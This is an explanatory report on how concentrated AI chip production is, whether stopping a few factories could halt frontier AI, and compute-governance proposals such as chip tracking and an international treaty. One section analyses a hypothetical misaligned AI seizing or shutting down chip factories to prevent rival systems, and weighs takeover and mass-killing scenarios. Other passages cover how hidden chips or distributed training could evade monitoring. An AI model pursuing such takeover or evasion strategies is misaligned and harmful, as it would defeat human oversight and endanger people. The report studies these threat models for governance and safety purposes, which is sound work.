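# How few factories make frontier AI chips, and whether stopping them would stop new AI

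## How an AI chip is made and what it would mean to stop production

An AI accelerator is a chip used to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia leads the market with its graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD sells a rival line, and Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centres. None of the four manufactures its own chips. They send their designs to a handful of manufacturers, mostly in East Asia, and above all to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

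AI developers train their strongest models on many thousands of accelerators at once, and they keep buying more. Some writers have concluded that anyone able to stop a small number of factories could keep rivals from building AI systems. This might be a government, a coalition of governments, or a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Testing this idea requires knowing which factories are needed to turn a chip design into a working accelerator, and what would count as stopping them.

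### From a design to a working accelerator

This section follows Nvidia's Rubin GPU because it is the company's current product. Nvidia sells the chip inside a computer system named Vera Rubin, and confirmed in its results of 17 November 2026 that the system had shipped.

Nvidia's engineers design Rubin's circuits with specialised software, then send the design files to outside manufacturers. Only American firms sell software with the full range of functions for the most advanced chips, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names outside companies for every phase of manufacturing: TSMC and Samsung for wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung for memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) for assembly and testing. Losing the design software would delay future chips but have little effect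 on Rubin, because the factory already has the files.

TSMC makes Rubin's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in a chip factory called a fab. The fab starts with a blank silicon wafer, a disc 12 inches across, and builds the circuits up in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away the unwanted material. According to CSIS, the whole process, from design software to final tests, has more than 500 steps, and production takes four to six months. One finished wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, according to the *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Each Rubin GPU uses two logic dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Nvidia says the GPU has 336 billion transistors in total.

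The printing step depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the light in older machines, so it can print finer lines and fit more transistors on a die that has already reached its maximum size. Lin explains in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that mass production of the most advanced logic chips requires EUV machines. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds them. Older deep ultraviolet machines can get fairly close. Lin notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is widely reported to have used them to make 7-nanometre chips, which are two generations behind the 3-nanometre process that TSMC uses for Rubin. (The nanometre figure is a generation label; a smaller one means a newer, denser process.) Fabs also rely on equipment makers such as ASML for spare parts, software updates and troubleshooting after the sale.

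A logic die this fast would sit idle much of the time if its data had to come from ordinary memory chips elsewhere on the circuit board. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) avoids this because it consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the logic die. Rubin carries up to 288 gigabytes of HBM in stacks twelve chips high, and the memory can deliver up to 22 terabytes a second, 2.8 times the rate of Blackwell, the previous Nvidia generation. The speed matters most when a model is producing an answer, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters and its stored record of the conversation for every new fragment of text. Nvidia's engineers describe this phase as limited by memory more than by arithmetic. The three makers of HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

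The dies and the memory are useless until a packaging plant joins them. TSMC's main method for this is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The plant places logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon full of fine wiring, then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the server. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), so accelerator designers wait in line for CoWoS. Failures at this step are expensive because they can ruin both the logic dies and the memory.

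Epoch AI estimates that testing a wafer and sawing it into dies takes roughly one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and final testing then take about eight more. Foxconn and other manufacturers then build the accelerators into servers.

Substrates and testing get less attention than EUV machines, but Nvidia has been spending heavily on both. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, counted billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts. The extra supply is due in 2027 and 2028. In November Nvidia added substrate agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and said it was expanding packaging capacity with Amkor and SPIL. A company seldom pays years ahead for something it can buy from many suppliers, so Nvidia probably regards these stages as possible limits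 on production too.

### Why the stages form a chain

An AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging, and extra capacity in one cannot make up for a shortage in another, so output equals the capacity of the scarcest stage. Within a stage, the capacities of suppliers who make the same part add together, so the stage stops completely only if all of its suppliers do. If a stage has only one supplier, losing that supplier stops the whole stage.

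Consider a hypothetical industry that makes accelerators in three stages. One logic maker can support 120 thousand accelerators a month. Three memory makers can support 50, 30 and 20 thousand, a total of 100 thousand. Two packagers can support 70 and 40 thousand, a total of 110 thousand. Memory has the least capacity, so the industry ships 100 thousand accelerators a month, and the logic maker and packagers have a little capacity to spare. Suppose also that after any accident the remaining companies cannot expand, and that no company holds inventory.

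| Suppliers lost | Logic | Memory | Packaging | Output (thousands a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Smallest memory maker | 120 | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| Largest memory maker | 120 | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| Smaller packager | 120 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Logic maker | 0 | 100 | 110 | 0 |
| Largest memory maker and smaller packager | 120 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Two largest memory makers | 120 | 20 | 110 | 20 |
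| Both packagers | 120 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Losing one supplier would cut accelerator production by anywhere from a fifth to all of it, depending on the supplier. Losing a second can shut down a whole stage, as losing both packagers would, or it can have no further effect. For example, without the largest memory maker, the industry can make only 50 thousand accelerators a month. It doesn't need the smaller packager's capacity of 40 thousand to do that, so losing that packager too wouldn't reduce production further. Adding up the separate losses therefore gives the wrong total, sometimes by a lot.

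The scarcest stage of production has changed over time. Epoch AI found that packaging set the limit from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity, and HBM became the tightest stage during 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Logic was less of a constraint because phones and PCs also use leading-edge wafers (the newest generations in volume production, roughly those sold as 5 nanometres and below), which could be redirected to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

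The effect of a partial loss therefore depends on the stage of production. If a tenth of HBM production disappeared, accelerator output would drop by about a tenth. If a tenth of leading-edge logic production disappeared, Nvidia and its rivals could probably outbid the phone makers for wafers and keep their output about the same. Outbidding other customers would not help if TSMC stopped production altogether. The capacity that AI chip companies could buy away from phone makers is also shrinking, because Rubin has moved to the newer 3-nanometre process, where AI chips will take a larger share of the wafers.

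Having several suppliers protects less against a stoppage when they can fail together. If each of the three invented memory makers has a one in ten chance of stopping in a given year, and their troubles are unrelated, the chance that all three stop in the same year is one in a thousand. If the same event would stop all three, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single supplier. Real memory makers do share some suppliers. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for EUV machines for SK Hynix, so at least one HBM maker depends on ASML, as TSMC does. One company's memory also can't always replace another's right away, because designers have to qualify each supplier's HBM for their chips. Epoch AI lists changes in those qualification schedules among the reasons HBM supply rose unevenly.

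### Three events that people call a halt

In the strongest sense, a halt means that no accelerators leave the factories. That would require the loss of an entire production stage, and shipments would continue for a while afterward. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator ships, so packages already in progress would keep coming out for a couple of months after the last wafer. Memory has to be on hand before packaging begins, so if HBM production stopped, shipments would last closer to eight weeks, plus however long the designers' stored memory lasted. Existing inventory would add to the delay. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at cost and covering all its products, from raw materials to finished goods. Epoch AI assumes that the finished and nearly finished accelerators in such a stockpile ship within about a quarter.

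A freeze is milder than a full stop because the factories keep working, but their output stops growing. That would still be a large change for such a fast-growing industry. According to analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI, TSMC could package between 13,000 and 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. In the invented example, a frozen industry would add 1.2 million accelerators a year to the world's stock, while a full stop would add none. The loss of ASML would look like a freeze at first. Fabs would get no new EUV machines, but they could keep using the ones they already own for as long as parts and maintenance lasted. If those ran out, the freeze could turn into a full stop.

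Factories could also keep making today's accelerators, and even make more of them, while the next generation never appears. Nvidia plans to follow Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026), drawing on Taiwanese press, reports that the chip will use TSMC's N3P process, a version of 3 nanometres, and a variant of CoWoS packaging. Rumours had pointed to four logic dies in one package, but packaging limits seem to have kept the design at two, so a weak stage can hold back a new generation even when every factory is running normally. If Rubin Ultra never arrived, Nvidia could keep selling Rubin, but buyers would lose the gain in efficiency. Gains between generations can be large. Nvidia advertises up to ten times as much work per unit of energy for Rubin as for Blackwell on tasks where AI agents act in many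 steps, though this is a vendor's best case.

None of the three halts would switch off the accelerators already in data centres, which would keep running.

### Firms, plants or countries

"How few" also depends on whether we count firms, plants or countries. In the invented industry, the three counts differ once we specify where its suppliers are.

In this hypothetical example, the logic maker owns four equal plants, three in country A and one in country B. Only one of the four can run the newest process. The larger packager owns two plants in country A, and the smaller packager owns one in country C. The memory makers have six plants between them in two other countries. No stage can expand without machines from a single toolmaker, which has two plants in one country. The table gives the smallest number of each unit whose loss would cause each halt.

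| Kind of halt | Firms | Plants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accelerators leave the factories | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Output stops growing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The next generation is not built | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every entry in the firm column is "one", so a claim about "one company" can be true and still tell a reader little. The figures in the top row come from different stages. The single firm is the logic maker, but the three plants are packaging plants, because the logic maker has four. Someone who had looked only at the number of firms would have picked the wrong weak point. Losing country A alone would cut output from 100 thousand to 30 thousand a month but not stop it completely, because one logic plant and one packager would remain.

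The number of suppliers for Nvidia's Rubin systems varies widely by production stage. TSMC alone makes Rubin's logic dies, although Nvidia also lists Samsung as a wafer supplier. Up to three firms supply the memory, and one firm makes the EUV machines used to produce the dies. In contrast, Nvidia announced in May 2026 that its partners were building Vera Rubin systems in more than 350 factories across 30 countries. Only the stages before server assembly are short of suppliers, so including server factories in the count makes the chain look far sturdier than it is.

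Plants are the hardest unit to use well because they differ so much in size and ability. CSIS calls the number of fabs in a country a poor measure of production capacity, since fabs vary in speed, in the share of good chips they produce and in how mature their processes are. Only a few of the 1,470 fabs in its data can make advanced chips. Even among those, plants of the same firm may run different processes, like the four in the invented example, and then one cannot simply take over from another.

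The best unit for counting chip production depends on what stops it. An earthquake or fire damages particular plants, a war or blockade cuts off a territory and every firm's plants in it, and a law applies to firms, sometimes across borders. Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. New American export controls then ended nearly all of that trade, according to Epoch AI. No factory stopped production, and American designers bought almost the whole HBM supply in the second half of 2025.

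## The argument that control of a few factories could decide who builds AI

American export rules could end a trade in millions of memory stacks because only three companies made them. Several writers have based a much broader argument, with four premises, on that kind of concentration.

1. Developers need large amounts of new compute (computing power) to build AI systems more capable than today's.
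2. Only a few plants, owned by a few firms, can make the chips that supply it.
3. Nobody can replace those plants quickly or build substitutes in secret.
4. Some actor could stop the plants for years, or decide who gets their output, without running short of chips itself.

An actor for whom all this held could decide who builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

All four premises are empirical. Researchers can estimate compute needs by extrapolating from past models, use market data and plant counts to see how few suppliers there are, and use construction records to estimate how fast a replacement could appear. The fourth premise is the hardest to check, because nobody has ever tried to stop the whole industry and the answer depends on who is trying. A government can close a firm on its own territory with a legal order. A hostile state would have to overcome other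 states' resistance, and an AI system would have to work through people or machines it had somehow brought under its control.

The word "new" matters in the first premise because stopping production would come too late if a rival could train its next model on chips it already owned. The main reason to expect developers to need new chips is how fast training has grown. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-2, and thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A training run of that size would take the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, which is far more than any developer owned when Belfield wrote. Belfield adds that the case weakens if larger models stop improving, if algorithms become much more efficient, or if developers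 learn to train across scattered data centres.

### Why chip factories stay few

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from the early 2010s by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is an early statement of the argument. Moore's law is the long-running tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. The essay compares two ways to build a machine as intelligent as a person. Copying a human brain in software would take enormous computing power, while writing an AI from scratch might take far less if programmers found efficient methods. Slower chip progress would therefore delay brain copies and make it likelier that AI written from scratch came first. Today's versions of the argument depend on a stronger claim, that AI itself requires huge quantities of hardware. The growth since then in the computing power used for training mostly supports that claim.

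Branwen's economic reasoning carries over unchanged. A fab costs so much that only a very large output can pay for it. The essay's figures rise from $1.5 billion for a fab in 1998 to an estimated $20 billion for TSMC's next one in 2017, doubling about every five years. Low wages are little help to a newcomer. Branwen quotes Brown and Linden's 2005 finding that labour was 16% of costs in American fabs using 200-millimetre wafers, and under 10% in newer ones using 300-millimetre wafers. Experience matters more, because a company that has already made many chips can make the next ones more cheaply and with fewer faults. As a result, the number of manufacturers fell from twenty for the 130-nanometre generation to five for the 22- and 20-nanometre generations.

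Branwen argues that pressure on the big fabs would not simply scatter production among many small ones, because the savings from scale are too large. Companies that did scatter production would pay more for every chip and progress would slow, which is what the regulator wanted.

That reply is persuasive about companies that have to make a profit, but weaker about governments, which can pay for a fab that loses money if they want the chips badly enough. China is already paying for a separate industry. The essay also quotes a 2003 analysis, according to which even a $100 billion fab would make sense if it produced transistors cheaply enough and someone could raise the money. High costs therefore keep the number of owners small, but a determined new owner could still enter.

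A fab's size also makes it hard to hide. Intel expected one of its projects to take about 10.5 million hours of construction work, and Branwen doubts that anyone could build a competitive fab in secret.

Branwen argues that a state or coalition of states could stop the industry by withholding research subsidies, regulating the fabs, or punishing companies that kept building, but that small groups could not. The effects of anything they did would be local and would set the industry back by years, not decades, because it would rebuild elsewhere and expand its remaining fabs. As evidence that chip progress is fragile, Branwen cites accidents that raised memory and disk prices, and notes that Moore's law has never faced serious opposition. Governments subsidised it for most of its history, so sixty years of steady progress is weak evidence of how it would fare against a government that wanted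 to stop it.

The essay leaves open whether anyone should want this. Branwen notes that slower computing would slow economic growth, that poverty kills people, and that the case for accepting such harms would have to be very solid.

### Turning a bottleneck into a policy

Most modern writers on the subject want to use the concentration of chip-making without shutting it down. The standard reference, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), starts from the three technical inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, so governments struggle to restrict them. Compute is easier to restrict because it is physical. Large clusters of chips draw enough power to be noticeable, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and regulators can count chips. The supply chain is also highly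 concentrated and inelastic, meaning that output can't rise quickly when demand does.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help governments do three things better. Governments could see who is building large systems, for example through an international registry of AI chips. They could influence which projects get compute, and even change the overall pace of AI progress. They could also enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run starts. The coauthors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

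Belfield, one of those authors, compares the chip supply chain with the one for nuclear materials. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI chip chain have only one to three companies. Belfield proposes a system modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The comparison is fair for suppliers but weaker for stocks, because AI chips, unlike enriched uranium, are ordinary commercial products that companies buy by the hundred thousand.

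The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose staff think that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also bring any cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Factories would keep making chips, and because there are so few factories, inspectors could follow each new chip from the plant to an approved data centre.

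Scher and colleagues also consider eliminating existing chips and the entire supply chain. A country that broke the agreement would then need perhaps a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, giving the others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues prefer the milder version because it lets people keep using today's AI, and they call this choice a compromise between safety and political viability.

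Some campaigners want the full dismantling, in which governments would buy out the chip companies, pay owners to hand in their accelerators, and check on one another. They think this is practicable because nearly all the crucial firms are in the United States or in places friendly to it. They also expect consumers to lose little besides AI, arguing that phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. That seems too optimistic, because AI accelerators took only a small share of advanced logic dies in 2025, so closing the leading-edge fabs would mostly take chips away from other products. People could use older generations of chips, but only if the older fabs had the capacity to supply them.

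Other strategists rely on deterrence. They expect a state to hold back from a bid for AI dominance if it believes its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The sabotage would target the AI project itself, and chip factories are relevant mainly to a parallel proposal that governments account for AI chips as they now account for fissile material. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) accepts that a restraint agreement might in extreme cases need military force to back it, and compares this with the most extreme efforts against nuclear proliferation.

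Barnett also works at MIRI and co-wrote the treaty proposal, so the two papers are not independent endorsements. The newer one is more useful as a list of ways the plan could fail, sorted by how hard they would be to reverse. Losing track of new chip production or letting chips spread widely would be difficult to reverse. Barnett thinks that undoing progress in algorithms would be almost impossible.

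### What stopping production would leave untouched

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because new ones come from a small number of plants and any rival manufacturing method would probably take decades to mature. Sold chips can be anywhere, and smuggled ones leave no formal records. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips in advance, and few armed forces would let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Relatively few large data centres now hold the vast majority of AI computing power, which makes sold chips easier to track, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast.

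Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Suppose a country hides 100,000 accelerators when the world has a million. If the world's stock then grows to ten million, the hidden share drops from 10% to 1%, but the country can still train the same model.

If the factories stopped, the old chips would matter even more, because no new ones would be added. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years. For most of that time, researchers could keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and says that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. The table starts from 100,000 GPUs, treats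 them as H100s, and shows how many would be enough to reach the same capability in the same training time as training methods improve.

| Years after the factories stop | Chips needed at 3-fold a year | Chips needed at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 4 | 1,200 | fewer than 1 |
| 6 | 140 | fewer than 1 |
| 8 | 15 | fewer than 1 |

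At the slow rate, the model would fit into a cluster below MIRI's 16-chip limit after about eight years, and at the fast rate after just over two. The fast rate is hard to believe as a sustained trend, and both rates would probably fall without new accelerators, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Still, even the slow rate, a 3-fold annual gain, would make the surviving chips about 240 times as effective over five years, so a country that lost half its chips to wear could train far better models than before.

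Distributed training could weaken the link further. If developers learn to train one model across many small clusters connected over the internet, each cluster could stay under the limit. Barnett suggests lowering the limit, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but admits that a competent opponent might evade the traffic checks. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without new training by letting it work longer on each problem.

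For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on more capable general AI. They consider this enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The restriction would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. On either account, control of the factories only delays more capable AI, and the length of the delay depends on how algorithms change in the meantime.

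Barnett points out that a model trained on many thousands of GPUs can run on a cluster of only a few. Halting chip production can therefore affect who builds the next system, but it would not stop someone who already has a dangerous model from using it.

### A misaligned AI that wants no rivals

Governments would use the factories to slow AI down. A misaligned AI might want them stopped so that no one could build a rival to it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first in ways that people alone could not. Scher and colleagues include the same motive in their list of reasons why an AI might cause human extinction. The AI wouldn't need to hate people, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if no equally capable system is working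 toward a different one.

Soares concludes that such an AI would kill everyone because that would be easier than monitoring people closely enough to catch every attempt to build a competitor while clever opponents tried to evade the monitoring.

The researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman dispute this in comments beneath the essay. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Shulman adds that assigning several superintelligent AI police to every person would take little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. If they are right, a powerful AI would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive and stop them from building a rival.

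Neither they nor Soares discusses the chip industry, but their exchange can be extended into a stronger argument. The AI in Soares's scenario worries about a second superintelligence. If people can't build one without new accelerators, the AI only has to deal with a few companies rather than watch eight billion people. It could leave everyone else alone, which would give them less reason to unite against it.

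Other writers give reasons why an AI might prefer suppressing a single industry to killing everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the possibility that killing fewer people would help an AI, for example by preserving human allies during a transitional period. Its rough guess is that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. That leaves most of the probability on outcomes in which some people survive and might try again. AI Impacts supplies another reason. An AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who run the power grid and replace broken parts, while one that suppressed a single industry would keep nearly all of them.

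But the AI runs on the same kind of chips. AI Impacts argues that killing all humans would be close to suicide for an AI because its GPUs would wear out within years, and the skills needed to make more are local, hard to write down, and spread across companies in many countries. Closing the factories would create the same problem more slowly. The AI could teach itself to make chips, but it would have to practise first, and people would notice that much more easily than a hidden intention. Persuading or coercing all the skilled workers seems harder than winning over one small group. A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that its author had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and had overlooked obvious partial solutions. One such solution, a stock of spare chips, would only delay the problem.

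An AI in this position would do better to control the factories than to close them, so that they supplied chips only to it. That would require large organisations to keep cooperating, and the political obstacles seem much like those a government would face.

The claim that suppressing one industry would take fewer resources than policing everyone also matters only for a moderately powerful AI. If Christiano and Shulman are right about a very powerful AI, it could police the whole population with almost no effort, so it would gain very little by watching only chip companies. A weak AI could not halt a protected industry in several countries. Some systems in between may be strong enough to stop the factories but too weak to manage people in general, but they are also the most likely to need the factories themselves. Soares gives a low probability to a future in which people survive but never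 get beyond a low level of technology.

The scenario also assumes that one AI gets far enough ahead to worry only about rivals that don't exist yet. Kraus (2025) doubts this in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, there could already be billions of highly capable AI agents, and some might resist a takeover. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and shut humans out. Either way, stopping the factories would not remove agents that already exist, because they run on chips that somebody already has, though it would make it harder for any of them to grow.

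The motive is plausible, but the step from that motive to controlling the factories is much less certain. It depends on all the same facts as the government version of the argument, and on an AI that has the right amount of power and can do without the chips.

### Governance asset or danger

Barnett calls the concentration of the supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". Barnett argues that governments should use export controls to stop chip-making equipment from spreading to more countries, or at least allow it only into countries that would probably accept inspections later. Each new supplier would be another source of chips to track.

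The same concentration also puts supply at risk. If a few firms make nearly all accelerators, an accident, a war or a hostile government could interrupt everyone's deliveries at once, and Branwen was already warning about a conflict over Taiwan. Even without an interruption, someone has to hold the power that comes with controlling the factories. Sastry and colleagues list centralisation of power among the main risks of governing compute. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement could help an authoritarian government, since it would centralise AI infrastructure and keep track of researchers. They argue that a race would be worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence.

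Part of the disagreement disappears because inspection doesn't require keeping the number of plants small. A country that wants to protect its supply needs plants in several places, so that no single event stops them all. An inspector mainly needs to know where every plant is and to have permission to enter it. If TSMC opened another fab in a country that accepts inspections, the inspector would have one more site to visit. A new manufacturer in a country that refuses them would be a much bigger loss for monitoring, even if its output were small, because one uninspected plant is enough to supply a hidden project. More plants under the same few owners would therefore make the industry harder to stop but only slightly harder to monitor.

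States still have conflicting interests. A government that expects to control the supply of chips has reason to keep production concentrated, while one that expects others to use that control against it has reason to develop a separate supply. Sastry and colleagues list this decoupling among the limits on compute governance, along with smuggling and other evasion. Export controls make the problem worse over time, because each order that cuts a country off from chips strengthens its case for paying to make its own.

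## Market data: how many firms make each part and how much capacity is spare

The argument for controlling AI through its factories assumes that only a few firms can make the chips and that nobody else could step in quickly. Market data bear on both assumptions. Market researchers estimate each supplier's share of sales, and Epoch AI also estimates who buys the output. The buyer estimates show how much capacity AI companies could take over from other customers if a supplier stopped.

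### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of a market and add the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, which is equivalent to about five and a half equal-sized firms.

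Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI industry, from the models people use down to the minerals in the hardware. The table gives the results for chips and the layers that depend on them. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
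| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier AI models | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

Regulators have focused mostly on the AI developers and cloud companies at the bottom of this table. Akimitsu argues that these are the least concentrated part of the industry, and that competition law can do little about the rest because the dominant suppliers are mostly abroad.

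The index divided by 10,000 also gives the average fraction of supply lost when one supplier fails, if each supplier's chance of being the one that fails equals its market share. This is about 42% for HBM and 14% for cloud computing. If the three memory makers were equally likely to fail, the average loss would be a third, whatever their shares.

Akimitsu leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers that a source groups together, so the scores are lower bounds. This matters little for CoWoS, since the missing 10% could add at most 100 points. The choice of market matters more. Akimitsu cites economists who warn that a concentration figure misleads when the market is too broad, and replies that each layer is a single step that buyers can't avoid. That is clearly true of EUV machines but less certain for packaging.

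### Lithography

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, so its score doesn't need to be calculated. The monopoly exists partly because EUV light is hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with extremely smooth mirrors. The machine produces the light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Nikon and Canon of Japan sell older types of lithography machine, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market.

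ASML also depends on specialised suppliers. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. A new competitor would need equivalents of both, and losing either would interrupt EUV machine production much as losing ASML would.

ASML has no spare capacity either. The company sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, and its order book for 2027 and 2028 is practically full, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026). Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, for a combined increase of 69%. ASML still warned that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in either year, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up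 with AI demand* (2026), and its chief executive now expects to expand by more than the original 30%.

In October 2025, ASML (2025) told investors only that it did not expect its 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. A year later, its quarterly sales had risen by more than half. Equipment makers have to commit to suppliers and staff long before they deliver a machine, so such a large unexpected rise in demand creates a queue that lasts for years.

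If fabs lost ASML, their output would level off before it fell, because installed machines would keep running. Capacity could grow a little for some months while fabs installed machines they had already received. After that, fabs could expand EUV capacity only by getting more out of the machines they had, and they would lose the upgrades that ASML sells for this purpose. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports that ASML's business in modernising installed machines had done surprisingly well.

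Suppose, for illustration, that fabs have 300 working EUV machines and that ASML would otherwise deliver 68 a year, its rate in the third quarter of 2026. After three years without ASML, the fabs would have 300 machines instead of 504, a shortfall of 40%, assuming they could keep every machine running. If a lack of parts and service disabled a tenth of the remaining machines each year, they would have about 219 after three years, a shortfall of 57%. Fabs could slow the decline by stripping some machines for parts to repair others. Even in the worse case, total output would be well above half its starting level, so the loss of ASML alone would not suddenly halt production.

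An interruption of a few months would be less serious, but ASML could not easily make up the lost machines. At its late-2026 production rate, it would build 17 fewer machines for each quarter lost, and customers have already reserved the later slots it might have used to catch up.

### Leading-edge logic

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge logic chips in volume. The most widely quoted market shares cover all chips that manufacturers make to order for other companies, which is a much larger market. TSMC had a record 72.5% of revenue in that larger market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer, at 5.4%. All three figures come from the market research firm TrendForce.

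These numbers include chips from older generations, which go into cars, televisions and power supplies. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in one quarter partly because electronics companies were stocking up on ordinary parts, so its share doesn't show that it is catching up in making the most advanced chips. The figures also leave out the chips that Intel makes for its own products.

A forecast from Luke Lin, an analyst at the research arm of the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, comes closer to the market that matters. Li (2026), in *Weekly news roundup*, reports that Lin expects TSMC's capacity at 3 and 2 nanometres to be seven to nine times that of Samsung and Intel in 2028. It is unclear from the report whether he is comparing TSMC with each rival separately or with the two together. TSMC would have 78% to 82% of the three companies' capacity in the first case and 88% to 90% in the second. The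 HHI would be between about 6,300 and 8,200, making logic more concentrated than memory and close to packaging.

Akimitsu gives no index for this stage and says only that Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication. That often-repeated figure comes from a 2021 report by Khan and colleagues, written before TSMC began volume production of the 3-nanometre process that Rubin uses, so it is out of date. TSMC is the only company making leading-edge chips in Taiwan, so the island's share cannot exceed the company's. Dependence on Taiwan is still very high, but Luke Lin's forecast implies that the island will have at most about 90% of 3- and 2-nanometre capacity in 2028, and less once TSMC's fabs abroad are excluded.

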